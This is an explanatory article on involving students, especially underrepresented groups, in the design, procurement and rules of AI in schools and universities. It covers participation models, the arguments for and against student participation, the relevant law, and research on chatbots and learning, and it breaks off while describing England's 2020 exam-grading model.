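# Involving underrepresented students in designing AI systems and rules for education

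## How AI rules for schools are made, and what participation means

Student participation in educational AI means involving students in decisions about the artificial intelligence that schools and universities use. This technology includes chatbots and other generative AI, which produces text or images on request; software that grades students or predicts their results; and AI detectors, which estimate how likely it is that AI wrote a text. Affected students are those to whom a system or rule applies, whether or not they use the system themselves. A pupil who has never used a chatbot becomes an affected student when her teacher runs her essay through a detector.

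Students could take part in three decisions about an AI system. Design determines what the system does, such as which data it learns from and what it shows to teachers. Procurement is the choice to buy a system, or to switch on a feature that the school already owns. Rules of use set out who may use the system, for what, and what happens to someone who breaks the rules. In participatory design, or co-design, designers share the design work with the people who will use a system or be affected by it. In participatory policy-making, the people subject to rules help to make them and have some influence on the outcome. Consultation is weaker, because those in charge ask for views but keep the whole decision. Students can have a large say in one decision and none in the others. For example, a class might write its own rules for a chatbot that its university licensed without asking any student.

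### Who decides now

Vendors usually decide how AI systems are designed, and schools may only get to choose whether to use them. For example, Google plans to give schools an "on/off" control for AI, according to an Education Week notice that ran beside Langreo's *Students Created a National AI Policy Framework. Here’s What It Includes* (2026).

Procurement in the United States falls mostly to school districts, the local bodies that run public schools, and they often deal with vendors with little help. *Leading Through Uncertainty* (Harrison, Pangelinan and Dusseault, 2026), from the Center on Reinventing Public Education (CRPE) at Arizona State University, reports on a survey of and interviews with staff of state education agencies. Of 28 states and territories, 12 had helped or planned to help districts with procurement or prices, and 15 had drawn up or planned a list of vetted tools. The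 sample leans towards states that were already busy with AI, so the national share is probably lower. The researchers also found that vendors typically have more staff and marketing capacity than the agencies, which struggle to check vendors' claims. Utah is an exception because it negotiated statewide contracts and runs part of the privacy vetting centrally. The State Educational Technology Directors Association has a procurement guide, but a representative told Education Week (2026) that buyers may need to ask further questions specific to AI. In universities, IT departments tend to handle vendor agreements and security, and EDUCAUSE Review's *In the Room Where It Happens* (2025) describes them as often deeply involved in the rules of use as well.

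AI rules for schools are made at several levels, and national governments set the broadest ones through AI strategies. Ghana's strategy for 2025 to 2035, for example, came from its ministry of communication and digital technology. In *Education-Centered Critical Policy Analysis of AI*, Nyaaba, Bugri and colleagues (2026) judged the strategy stronger on national readiness for AI than on what schools should do, and found its provisions for participation underdeveloped.

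American states mostly advise schools on AI. In November 2023, only California and Oregon had issued guidance (Axios, 2023, *How states are guiding schools to think about AI*). By January 2026, Boser and Hensley (2026, *What States Get Wrong In Their AI Education Guidance*) counted 34 states and Puerto Rico, and in September the education organisation Playlab counted 40 states and Puerto Rico. Binding rules are rarer but spreading. Education Week's running tally of states with a comprehensive school AI policy rose from five in April (Peetz Stephens, 2026, *Students Will Take the Lead on Crafting a Model AI Policy*) to seven in August (Langreo), and has since reached at least 11 (Education Week, 2025, updated since). Ohio, for example, gave every district and charter school until July 1, 2026 to adopt the state's model policy or write one aligned with it. Four states (Arkansas, Illinois, Ohio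 and Tennessee) require both districts and colleges to have formal policies (Donadel, 2026, *Here are states’ 3 highest priorities in developing AI policy*). More may follow, since FutureEd (2026) was tracking 71 bills on AI in classroom instruction across 27 states during the 2026 session.

Estimates of how many districts have AI rules depend a good deal on who is surveyed. The Consortium for School Networking, an association of school technology leaders, found AI guidelines in 79% of districts in 2026, up from 57% a year earlier, according to Feedbagel's *79% of School Districts Now Have AI Guidelines*. The consortium surveyed 607 education technology leaders in 44 states, according to its survey partner, Sogolytics. In an October 2025 survey of teachers that Peetz Stephens cites, 13% said that their district had an AI policy and had made it clear to both teachers and students. Some of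 the gap comes from the surveys' timing, and a district can have guidelines without having a policy. A technology director can also truthfully report guidelines that few teachers have seen.

Teachers then make many of the actual decisions. Britten (2026), in *The National AI Policy Landscape in K–12 Education*, coded the public documents of 122 districts and schools in 38 states. In 44% of them, students may use AI only with the individual teacher's permission. About a quarter restrict AI tightly or prohibit it. Nearly two-thirds are written mainly for students, and the documents largely leave out staff use and procurement. Only 15.6% refer to state guidance, although 63% of the districts and schools are in states that have some. That guidance may not help teachers much with their most pressing problem, cheating. Altavena (2026), in *As students use AI to cheat, state guidelines offer teachers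 little help*, found few concrete strategies in it for preventing or detecting cheating.

Universities delegate in much the same way. Fewer than 40% of the institutions in a 2025 survey by EDUCAUSE, an association for technology in higher education, had an acceptable-use policy for AI. Where policies exist, instructors have wide discretion, according to two reviews cited in *Mapping the Authorized Boundary* (2026), one of 116 US research universities and one of 343 universities in five countries. Some universities do have a central body. Of the 91 university policies collected in *Beyond Detection* (2026), 29 came from institutions with their own AI hub, committee, task force or framework.

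No published count seems to exist of how many AI policies at American schools or universities students helped to write, and EDUCAUSE Review says it is "not clear" who gets to take part. The prevailing view, stated in *Participatory, not Punitive* (2026), is that most university AI policies are written without students and focus on penalising misuse. But a Colorado non-profit put students on the task force that wrote the state's AI roadmap for schools, alongside teachers, district leaders and business leaders. Britten credits the most durable policies in her sample to committees that included students and parents, but does not say how many there were or give a measure of durability.

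### Degrees of participation

Students on a committee can have a great deal of influence or almost none, and writers on participation have built several scales to measure how much. An invented case helps to compare these scales. A school district forms an AI committee of four teachers, two administrators, the IT manager and two students. An assistant superintendent picks both students from the robotics club, and they join at the third of five meetings. By then the district has bought a chatbot licence and an AI detector, leaving only a draft of the rules to work on. The students ask the district to drop the detector and to give anyone it flags a right of appeal. The committee agrees to the right of appeal but votes seven to two to keep the detector. The school board adopts the rules, and nobody tells the students why the detector was kept.

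The oldest of the scales, a ladder with eight rungs, comes from city planning. In *A Ladder Of Citizen Participation*, Arnstein (1969) drew on American urban renewal and anti-poverty programmes, including Model Cities, where she had been chief adviser on citizen participation. She defined participation as the redistribution of power to people who lack it.

| Arnstein's rung | What happens | Her grouping |
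|---|---|---|
| 1. Manipulation | Officials use an advisory board to win support | Non-participation |
| 2. Therapy | Officials set out to "cure" the participants | Non-participation |
| 3. Informing | Information flows one way, often late | Tokenism |
| 4. Consultation | Officials collect opinions and promise nothing | Tokenism |
| 5. Placation | Participants advise; officials keep the right to decide | Tokenism |
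| 6. Partnership | Both sides negotiate and share decisions | Citizen power |
| 7. Delegated power | Participants hold the dominant say over a programme | Citizen power |
| 8. Citizen control | Participants govern the programme | Citizen power |

Tokenism, as Arnstein and most later writers use the term, is participation that appears to give people influence but doesn't. The invented committee is a clear example of placation. Arnstein's example is a board with a few hand-picked "worthy" poor people who answer to no constituency and whom the majority can easily outvote. The two students reached only the third rung on procurement, because they learned of the purchase after it had happened, and they had no part in design.

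Arnstein's criticism of surveys also applies to schools, where a questionnaire is the cheapest way to involve students. She wrote that survey after survey had "documented" that poor mothers most wanted small playgrounds, but that most of the women had answered without knowing their options. Had they known that free prepaid health insurance was possible, they might have ranked playgrounds lower. Students are in the same position when a form asks how their district should use a detector and they have never heard that the district could do without one.

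Hart (1992), in the UNICEF essay *Children's Participation*, adapted the ladder for young people. Its three lowest rungs are manipulation, decoration (children in T-shirts at an event they do not understand) and tokenism. Genuine participation begins at the fourth, "assigned but informed", and Hart sets four requirements for it: the children understand the project's aims, know who decided to involve them and why, have a meaningful role, and volunteer after someone has explained the project to them. The higher rungs are, in ascending order, "consulted and informed", projects that adults start but in which they share decisions with children, projects that children start and direct, and projects that children start but in which they share decisions with adults.

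Arnstein classes consultation as tokenism, but Hart counts it as genuine participation if the children understand the process and adults take their opinions seriously. He is strict about selection and feedback. His example of tokenism is a conference panel for which adults choose "articulate, charming children" who have had little preparation and have not talked to the peers they supposedly represent. The robotics-club students come close to that. Hart assigns consultation with no feedback at all to the bottom rung, manipulation, so the silence about the detector would count heavily against the district. The appeal that the students won counts in the district's favour, so it is hard to place the whole committee on one rung. Hart warned against using the ladder as a simple measuring stick. He argued that children need not always work at the highest rung, provided they can choose how far to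 be involved.

The third model starts from law. Article 12 of the United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child gives every child capable of forming a view the right to express it in all matters affecting the child, and requires "due weight" for that view according to age and maturity. Lundy (2007), in *'Voice' is not enough*, argued that stock phrases such as "pupil voice" shrink this obligation to letting children speak. Laura Lundy, a professor of children's rights in Belfast, divided it into four conditions, which she defines in slides for the European Agency for Special Needs and Inclusive Education:

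- Space: children must have the opportunity to express a view.
- Voice: adults must help them to express it.
- Audience: someone must listen to the view.
- Influence: someone must act on the view, "as appropriate".

The EU Children's Participation Platform's *The Lundy model of child participation* (2024) describes the model's order as chronological. Ireland built the model into its national participation strategy for 2015 to 2020, with a checklist for organisations. Lang's *Giving Children a Voice in Sport* (2023) reproduces the checklist questions, which are concrete enough to apply to the invented committee. One is whether the students had the information they needed to form a view. They had only part of it if nobody showed them the purchase contract or the detector's error rates. Another is whether the body that hears the students has the power to decide. The committee could recommend,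 but the board decided, and the students never met the board. A third is whether the students received feedback with reasons, which they did not on the detector.

The models lead to different judgements once the district tries to do better. Suppose students elect representatives who join before the purchase and see the error rates, and the board answers each of their proposals in writing. Hart would have grounds to call this arrangement "consulted and informed". It could meet all of Lundy's conditions even if the board kept the detector, because giving students' views due weight does not require giving students a veto. Arnstein would still call it placation, since the board keeps the right to decide. For partnership, she wanted something like the terms that residents of one Philadelphia neighbourhood obtained: five of the eleven seats on the policy committee, money for their own staff, and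 a rule that officials had to settle any differences with them before a plan went to the city council.

The disagreement is about whether participation means holding power or getting a proper hearing from those who hold it. The answer depends partly on age. Article 12 covers people under 18 and allows adults to weigh a child's view by maturity. Most university students are adults, so that reason for keeping the decision from them does not apply, and Arnstein's standard of holding power is harder to dismiss in their case. She named universities as places where the struggle over student power had already begun.

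### Two meanings of "underrepresented"

Arnstein acknowledged that her ladder treats the powerless as one bloc, although they have competing interests and divisions of their own. The word "underrepresented" can also obscure differences among students. In a wide sense, it describes students as a whole. Nyaaba and colleagues cite research on national AI policy in which governments, industry, academics and technical experts are far more visible than the people who will live with the results. "Affected students" is a clearer term for this wide sense. More usually, underrepresented students are those from particular groups, defined for example by race, first language, disability or income, that have little presence in decisions about education and technology, and a room full of students may include none of them.

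Selecting student representatives can favour those who already use AI. Peetz Stephens describes how a California district of 17,000 students chose its two delegates to a national workshop on school AI policy. Ten students applied, each with a video about their interest and their experience of working with AI, and the district sent the two with the highest scores. One was enrolled in its AI career programme and the other had used AI to help develop a non-profit. Both were well equipped to debate the subject, but a student who avoids AI, or who has no good device at home, would probably not have scored well. Officials studying Model Cities in 1968 similarly noticed that the residents who took part came more from the upwardly mobile working class than from the unemployed or the young.

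Giving each category of student one seat on a committee does not make the committee representative. EDUCAUSE Review uses the term "representation fallacy" for treating one invited person's presence as broad representation. A blind student, for example, cannot report what happens to the essays of classmates who write in a second language. Practical arrangements also exclude people. Members cannot take part if the committee meets when they have to be at work.

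Five questions bring these distinctions to bear on any actual case:

1. Who chose the participants? Election by peers, open application, random selection and a head teacher's invitation produce different rooms, and the groups present need naming.
2. At what stage did they come in? Students who arrive after the purchase can shape the rules of use and little else.
3. What power did they have? They may have decided, held a share of the votes, advised a body that had to reply, or advised one that did not.
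4. What changed? A list of recommendations is an output. A different rule, contract or piece of software is a result, and so is a refusal with reasons, though a lesser one.
5. What did anyone measure about trust? Students may say they trust the people who ran a workshop, the institution or the AI system, and an answer about one is poor evidence about the others. Trust is warranted only if the system or institution in fact behaves as the person trusting it expects, so a survey of feelings needs a check on conduct beside it, such as how often a detector flags a student's own work as AI-written.

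## The arguments for including affected students, and the objections

Advocates of student participation mainly argue that students know things about AI that decision-makers do not, that people should have a say in the rules that bind them, that children have a right to be heard, and that people trust a process more when they have had a voice in it. These arguments support different amounts of participation. A school can learn much of what students know from a good survey, but it may have to share the decision with them if it wants its rules to be legitimate.

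### Knowledge

1. Students know how they and their classmates use AI, and where it harms them.
2. Teachers, officials and vendors cannot easily learn this from anyone else.
3. People make better decisions about AI when they know it.
4. So decision-makers should involve students.

Nyaaba and colleagues make a version of this argument, calling participation an "implementation condition" as well as a democratic value. They cite research in which American middle and high school students raised concerns about surveillance, fairness, consent and over-reliance. Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Co-designing AI with Youth Partners*, note that software meant to support group work can bring new kinds of surveillance into a classroom. They argue that designers have an ethical responsibility to hear young people's hopes and worries from the start.

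Some harms are hard for people outside the affected group to see. In *Responsible AI in Education Begins with Centering and Listening to Communities*, Forte (2026) describes a pupil called Ana who writes about her grandmother's job in a bodega. An AI feedback tool flags her Spanish words and recommends making the story "more universally relatable". A vendor that tested only whether the feedback was grammatical would miss this problem. Forte, who heads the American education organisation EdTrust, names no school or product, so the case is better read as an illustration than as evidence. But participants in EdTrust's focus groups in Massachusetts did express a fear that AI would penalise multilingual learners.

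The main objection is that students can be wrong about what helps them learn. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025) reports the best-known evidence, a field experiment with nearly a thousand students in about fifty classes at a high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a mathematics topic, the students worked through practice problems, and they then sat an exam on very similar problems without notes or laptops. The practice and the exam both counted towards their grades.

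The classes differed only in the help available during practice. One group had their notes and textbook. A second had GPT Base, a chatbot much like the ChatGPT of the time. A third had GPT Tutor, which used the same model, GPT-4, with instructions to give hints and withhold answers. Teachers also gave it correct solutions and a list of common mistakes. Bastani and colleagues report the following results. For the two AI groups, the scores are the no-AI average plus the estimated effect of the tool.

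| Help during practice | Practice score (out of 100) | Exam score (out of 100) | How students thought AI had affected them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook | 28.4 | 32.1 | Not applicable |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 | No worse on the exam, no less learning |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 | Significantly better on the exam |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and cut exam scores by 17%, and its users did not notice the loss. GPT Tutor raised practice scores by 127% and made no detectable difference to exam scores, although its users thought it had. The most common message to GPT Base was "What is the answer?" When the researchers asked the chatbot that question, it answered correctly only 51% of the time. They still attribute the lost learning mainly to students using the chatbot as a crutch, so a more accurate chatbot would not necessarily prevent it. The experiment covered one subject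 in one school. *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* (Dolan, 2026) notes that chatbots were still a novelty there.

Newer research has not settled how often students notice that they are learning less. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, with AI allowed for some and forbidden for others. On a test taken without AI a week later, the group that had been allowed AI scored 3.9 percentage points higher. Students in that group estimated on average that AI had added 3.0 points, close to the actual difference, while students in the other group thought it would have added 25.5. Experience with AI seems to have made expectations more realistic, but AI helped in this experiment, so the result doesn't show whether students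 would have noticed harm. The average estimate could also be accurate even if many individual estimates were wrong.

Few researchers measure how accurately learners judge their own learning. *Metacognition in AI-Supported Second Language Learning*, a review of studies from 2016 to 2026, found only one that did. Most of the studies relied on learners' reports of how they had planned and monitored their work.

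Many students do believe that AI is bad for them in general. The research organisation RAND surveyed over 1,200 American students, from middle school through college, in December 2025 for Schwartz and Diliberti's *More Students Use AI for Homework* (2026). According to *Students Think AI Hurts Their Thinking. They Use It Anyway* (2026), 67% agreed that using AI for schoolwork harms critical thinking, up from 54% in February, and 62% used it for homework. Schwartz cautioned in Education Week that students' belief in the harm is not proof of it. The belief is also compatible with what happened in Turkey, since a student can think that AI makes people lazy and still finish her own chatbot session feeling that she has understood the topic.

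Students' unsupervised use of AI may be an even worse guide to design than what they say about it, because a vendor that treated heavy use as a sign of a good product would build one that gives students answers. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Cosyn and colleagues, 2026) examined 3.2 million interactions with ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. It compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with graphing problems, which are harder to hand over. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, time spent on word problems fell by 31.3% among high-school students and 26.9% among college students. According to FutureEd's *Math Students May Learn Less Using AI*, the share of word problems that students got right on supervised college placement tests dropped from about 80% to about 60%, while performance on graphing problems held up. The researchers could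 not see whether any particular student was using AI, but the contrast between the two kinds of problem makes other explanations, such as lost schooling in the pandemic, less likely.

But when asked what they want from an AI tutor, students mostly don't ask for one that gives them answers. Of the 330 students surveyed in *Help Me, But Don't Track Me* (2026), only 3.0% wanted a tutor to give them the correct answer directly. In open comments, 54.9% said it never should. The tutor they described was closer to GPT Tutor than to GPT Base. An experiment by Li, Liu and Ye with 583 students on analytics courses seems to show the same gap between what students think is better and what they tend to use. According to *The Answer Machine*, a blog review of the experiment, students rated a chatbot that withheld final answers more highly than standard ChatGPT and learned more from it, but used the standard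 version 12.9% more.

Students are not the only people who misjudge AI. Contractor and Reyes cite a 2025 study by Becker and colleagues in which experienced software developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, when it had made them 19% slower. If such mistakes disqualified people from helping to choose AI tools, they would disqualify most teachers and administrators too.

The objection therefore defeats only a strong version of the argument, in which students' preferences determine what is good for learning. Tests are the right way to judge that, but students are still the best source on what they use a chatbot for the night before a deadline, or how its feedback changes a story about a grandmother. A school can also show students the test results before asking what they want. The exam scores from Turkey, for example, would give a student a reason to choose GPT Tutor that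 she might never discover by using GPT Base.

### Legitimacy

1. Rules about AI bind students, who can lose marks or even a degree for breaking them.
2. People should have a say in the rules that bind them.
3. So students should have a say in rules about AI.

This argument would hold even if students had nothing to teach the rule-makers. If a committee of experts wrote exactly the rules that students would have written, the students could still object that nobody had asked them. Talbot and Shields (2026) make this point in *Students, Families, and Educators Should Decide the Future of AI in Schools*, arguing that students and communities must be "co-authors" of the future that others are building around them, not just its users.

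Schools are not usually democracies. Teachers, for example, can set exams without a class vote. Elected school boards and legislatures can also claim to have made their rules democratically. That claim is weaker for pupils, most of whom are too young to vote. University students can vote in public elections, but the public does not elect the committee that writes their university's AI policy. The principle that people should have a say does not specify how much, so it could support anything from a real hearing to a share of the votes.

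Madaio (2026) raises a different difficulty in *Who Controls the Curriculum for AI?*, which is that the people who get a say may not be those who need it most. He compares participatory design of educational AI with the long American fight over who controls what schools teach, drawing on the historian Campbell Scribner's account of twentieth-century conflicts between local communities and district, state and national governments. Campaigners for local control appealed to the memory of a one-room schoolhouse where parents could supposedly watch over their children's education. In Scribner's account, this praise of local wisdom was often "a mask for racial and class bias". In the 1990s, campaigners also used the language of local control to get courts to lift desegregation orders. More recent campaigns to remove books from schools have disproportionately targeted books by or about women, people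 of colour and LGBTQ people.

Madaio's explanation is partly practical. School board meetings and town halls favour people who have free evenings, local standing and practice at arguing, a pattern the political theorist Iris Marion Young called "representation by loudmouths". Such meetings are also built on the assumption that everyone shares the same basic goals, though families in one district may not. If an AI company or a school district invites "the community" to shape a tutoring system, the people favoured by these meetings are likely to be the ones who come.

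Madaio thinks the way companies build AI makes this worse. He describes a model's training data as its curriculum, because the data shapes both what an AI tutor teaches and the values it passes on without stating them. Developers of earlier tutoring software often trained a model on data for one purpose. Now a few companies train very large models once, supply them to schools everywhere, and keep the training data secret. A community can comment on a chatbot's answers but has little influence over the data used to train it. Some companies and researchers propose to collect preferences from many people and combine them by computer. Madaio objects that people who contribute preferences this way never have to meet anyone who disagrees with them.

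Giving every student a vote may not protect those at greatest risk. Suppose that 100 students vote on whether their school should use an AI detector. Ninety write in their first language and expect the detector to catch cheats. Ten write in a second language and fear false accusations. If everyone votes in their own interest, the school adopts the detector by 90 votes to 10, and the ten are no safer than if the head teacher had adopted it alone.

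Madaio's evidence is limited because most of it concerns adults, especially parents and voters, and he argues from history without examining a case in which participation made an AI system worse for a minority. Excluding students also leaves the decisions to vendors and officials, who already have power. Madaio wants to keep participation and make AI design a place where groups can openly contest each other's demands. He counts refusing a technology as one legitimate response to it.

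If this reply is right, a legitimate process would seek out the students at greatest risk, record disagreements instead of reporting only the average view, and let participants argue for having no detector. The school might also guarantee some protections that a majority couldn't remove, such as a right of appeal for anyone the software flags.

### Legal rights

1. Children have a right to express their views in all matters that affect them, and adults must give those views due weight.
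2. The choice of an AI system that grades, sorts or monitors pupils affects them.
3. So the adults making that choice must hear pupils' views.

The first premise restates Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which binds the countries that have ratified it. Those countries "shall assure" children's right to express their views on matters that affect them, so they cannot choose whether to grant it. Article 12 also gives a child the opportunity to be heard in judicial and administrative proceedings, directly or through a representative. The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child, which monitors the convention, counts school suspensions and expulsions among such proceedings. A pupil facing expulsion over alleged AI use should therefore get a hearing, whether or not pupils helped write the rule.

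The convention does not prescribe a method for hearing children's views on policy, so a country could use a survey, a pupil council or a committee with voting members. Its gaps in coverage matter more, because it leaves out most university students, who are adults, and does not bind the United States, which signed it in 1995 but never ratified it.

General Comment 25, which the same committee adopted in 2021, applies the convention to the digital environment. It says that states should involve all children when developing laws, policies and services in this area, and should give due weight to their views. It also says states should make sure that digital service providers engage with children and consider their views when developing products. Two of its safeguards are especially relevant to underrepresented students. Consultations should include children who lack technology or the skills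 to use it, and taking part should not expose children to undue monitoring. A general comment is an authoritative interpretation of a treaty, but it does not bind states as the treaty does. General Comment 25 is also directed at states, so a school or vendor has a duty to consult only if national law creates one.

Data protection law applies more directly to individual schools. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation must carry out an impact assessment before it processes personal data in a way likely to put people's rights at high risk. A school that plans to use AI to profile its pupils may well have to do one. Article 35(9) says the organisation must seek the views of the people concerned, or their representatives, "where appropriate". It may protect commercial or public interests and the security of its systems while doing so.

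The words "where appropriate" allow the school to ask parents or a student union instead of the pupils themselves, or to conclude that asking anyone would be inappropriate. European data protection authorities advise organisations to record why they did not seek views, or why they went against the views they received. Students can ask for that record, but the advice does not entitle them to take part in the decision. The article also covers only the processing of personal data, so a ban on using chatbots for coursework, for example, would not normally trigger it.

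The EU AI Act treats several educational uses of AI as high-risk:

- deciding on admissions or assigning students to institutions
- evaluating learning outcomes, including when the results steer a student's learning
- assessing what level of education a person will receive
- monitoring students for prohibited behaviour during tests

Systems that perform only narrow or preparatory tasks can be exempt from the high-risk label, unless they profile people. It is less clear whether an AI detector that a teacher runs on homework counts as monitoring "during tests".

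For high-risk systems, the Act requires providers to manage risks, use suitable data and allow for human oversight. Institutions must tell people when such a system makes decisions about them or helps to make them. People significantly affected by a decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role. Public bodies must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before first using a high-risk system. The Act's preamble suggests involving representatives of affected groups in that assessment, but its articles do not require it. Employers must inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, but the Act creates no matching duty towards student councils. It encourages stakeholder participation in design only through voluntary codes of conduct.

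Most of these duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for the educational uses listed above and August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. A ban on schools and universities using AI to infer students' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, has applied since February 2, 2025.

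A sceptic could fairly say that these laws do very little to guarantee student participation. The convention has the firmest language but the widest gaps in coverage. The European laws can bind a school or its vendor directly, but they leave student participation almost entirely to their discretion. As a claim about what courts will enforce, the argument from rights is weak in much of the world, and weakest in the United States. Its defenders can reasonably answer that children keep their right to be heard even if a senate fails to ratify a treaty, just as they keep their interest in a fair grade. But this answer turns the legal argument into a moral one, which has to explain why children are owed a hearing. The reasons it can give are much the same as those in the argument from legitimacy.

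### Trust

1. People judge a decision process to be fairer when they have had a voice in it.
2. Students who judge a process to be fair are more likely to trust the institution and follow its rules.
3. Schools need that trust for their AI rules to work.
4. So schools should give students a voice.

Psychologists call the judgement in the first premise procedural fairness, which is how fair a process seems, whether or not its outcome is welcome. In *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice*, Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990) tested how a chance to comment affects it. In a laboratory, they gave undergraduates a work task and a goal for how much to produce. Some students could comment on the goal before the experimenter set it. Others could comment only afterwards, when their opinions could no longer change it. The rest could not comment at all.

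Students who spoke before the decision judged the procedure fairest, but those who spoke afterwards judged it fairer than those who had no chance to speak did. Feeling in control of the goal explained only part of the effect. One explanation for the rest is that people take being heard as a sign of respect from the group or its leaders, and they value that respect even when it changes nothing else.

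This finding supports the argument but also reveals its most serious weakness. If speaking makes a process feel fairer even when the decision has already been made, an institution can win trust without giving up any power. For example, a district could hold a well-run listening session after signing a contract for an AI detector, and a survey might then show that students consider the process fairer. Their trust would be misplaced if they believed the district would act on what they said. Tokenism can therefore waste students' time and also lead them to stop questioning a system that they have good reason to question.

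In *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), Sloane, Moss and colleagues warned machine-learning researchers against this kind of misuse, which they called "participation-washing". They describe how cities began to require participation workshops before approving planning projects, and how these workshops could become performances in which experts ignored what people told them. Organisers have also used participation to overcome resistance to decisions they had already made, for example in international development. In *Power to the People?* (2022), Birhane, Isaac and colleagues make a related point about American companies that adopted participatory design for office technology in the 1970s and 1980s. The companies wanted better products at lower cost, and the people who helped to design them did not need to gain power or any other benefit.

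A defender of the trust argument can reply that fake participation is bad strategy. In the 1990 experiment, letting people speak before the decision had a larger effect than letting them speak after it. Research from the late 1970s by the psychologist Robert Folger and colleagues also found a "frustration effect," in which people who had a voice and still got an unfair result were, under some conditions, more dissatisfied than people who had none. Students who learn that the contract was signed on Monday may trust the district less than if it had never held the session.

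A school administrator might reasonably object that that deterrent is weak. Many students leave before they can compare what they asked for with what happened, and the students who replace them may know nothing about the last consultation.

A school therefore needs the other arguments as a reason to listen properly, because the trust argument only gives it a reason to appear to listen.

### The work of taking part

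Even sincere participation takes students' time and effort, and it demands more of some students than others. Sloane and colleagues distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice. Participation as work includes the unnoticed labour that improves AI systems, such as labelling images or correcting a program's mistakes. They argue that companies should ask people's consent for this work, let them opt out and offer to pay them. Those conditions are hard to meet in a classroom. A pupil whose teacher assigns an AI tutor can't easily decline to use it, and her corrections may help the vendor sell a better product.

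Consultation takes more visible effort, and students from small groups do more than their share of it. Suppose a university has 1,000 students, 20 of whom are deaf, and ten committees with six student seats each. It reserves one seat on every committee for a deaf student. If nobody serves twice, half of the deaf students will sit on a committee, compared with about 5% of the hearing students. Padilla (1994), in *Ethnic Minority Scholars, Research, and Mentoring*, called a similar burden on academics from ethnic minorities "cultural taxation". Universities expected them to sit on committees and explain their group to colleagues, and gave them little credit for it. A student who has to keep explaining how software misreads people like her also has to revisit experiences that may have been humiliating.

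This conflicts with the remedy for Madaio's problem, because reserved seats stop a majority from taking every place but increase the demands on the few students who qualify for them. Paying students or giving them course credit helps, as does reusing what a group has already told the institution. A school can also invite several students from a group and let them disagree, so that no one has to speak for the others. And it can accept a refusal without treating it as a lack of interest.

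Sloane and colleagues reserve the term "participation as justice" for long-term partnerships that benefit both sides, and they doubt that these fit easily with the business of selling software. A software company makes money by selling a product built in one place to many others at little extra cost, while a partnership needs new time and money in each place. If students in one district spend a year helping to design an AI tutor, the vendor can advertise it everywhere as co-designed with students, including in schools where no students were consulted.

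## England's 2020 exam-grading algorithm

On 18 March 2020, as coronavirus closed schools, the British government cancelled that summer's GCSEs and A levels, the exams that pupils in England usually take at 16 and 18. Universities choose students largely by their A-level grades, so ministers still wanted pupils to receive grades. On 31 March the education secretary directed Ofqual, England's exams regulator, to produce them using a standard method across schools, with a similar spread of results to earlier years. Ofqual built a model that calculated A-level grades for about 275,000 students, who received them on 13 August. Ofqual withdrew these grades four days later.

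The model was a statistical formula, not machine learning. Ofqual's staff wrote it and chose it after testing several alternatives, and someone with the data could have checked a grade on a spreadsheet. It is still relevant to AI because, like many AI systems, it used data about other people to make decisions about individuals. In *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence*, the Office for Statistics Regulation (2021) reviewed the grading models of all four UK nations and concluded that the lessons also apply to AI. It noted that people often use "algorithm", "statistical model" and "AI" for the same thing.

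### How the model worked

Schools sent the exam boards two judgements about each pupil in each subject: the grade the pupil would most likely have got in the exam and the pupil's rank among the school's other candidates. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), the technical report on the model, justifies the use of ranks by citing research suggesting that people are better at comparing one pupil with another than at judging a pupil against an abstract standard. In earlier studies, teachers got roughly half of their predicted grades right, set a third too high and a sixth too low. Ofqual told schools not to reveal either judgement to pupils or parents, so that nobody could put pressure on the teachers.

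The teachers' A-level grades turned out to be far higher than any recent results. They would have raised the share of entries graded A or above from 25.2% in 2019 to 37.7%. Nearly all the teachers whom Ofqual interviewed had predicted how pupils would do on a good day. For classes of ordinary size, Ofqual therefore set the teachers' grades aside and kept only the ranks. It worked out how many of each grade a school should get and handed them out from the top of the list. For A levels, the calculation went like this:

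1. Take the share of the school's pupils who reached a given grade or better in that subject from 2017 to 2019.
2. Sort pupils nationally into ten bands by their GCSE results, and find how often each band reached that grade.
3. Apply those national rates to the school's past pupils, to get the share who would have reached the grade if the school had been typical.
4. Do the same for this year's class.
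5. Adjust the school's past share by the difference between the two predictions, because it indicates whether this year's class is stronger or weaker than earlier ones.

As a formula:

predicted share = past share + r × (share predicted for this year's class − share predicted for past classes)

Here r is the fraction of pupils whose earlier results were on record. If the fraction differed between past and present pupils, Ofqual used the lower one. The adjustment had less effect when fewer pupils had records.

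Suppose that 5% of a school's past pupils got an A*, the top grade. The national rates predict 10% for this year's class and 4% for past classes, and r is 0.8. The predicted share is 5 + 0.8 × (10 − 4) = 9.8%, or about two pupils in a class of 20. The algorithm subtracted a half from each pupil's rank, divided by the class size, and awarded the grade if the result was no higher than the predicted share. The second-ranked pupil, at 7.5%, gets an A*, but the third, at 12.5%, does not, however good she is. Finally, the exam boards put pupils from all schools on one national scale and set the grade boundaries to match a national prediction for the subject, which could change the grades of pupils close to a boundary.

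Ofqual treated small classes differently because a few past results are a poor guide to the next few. It measured size by the harmonic mean of the number of pupils entered in 2020 and the number of past pupils, an average that is closer to the smaller number. If this mean was below 5, or the school had no past results in the subject, Ofqual used the teachers' grades. Above 15, it used only the model, and in between it blended the two. For example, a class of eight at a school with 24 past pupils has a harmonic mean of 12, so the teachers' grades got a weight of 30%.

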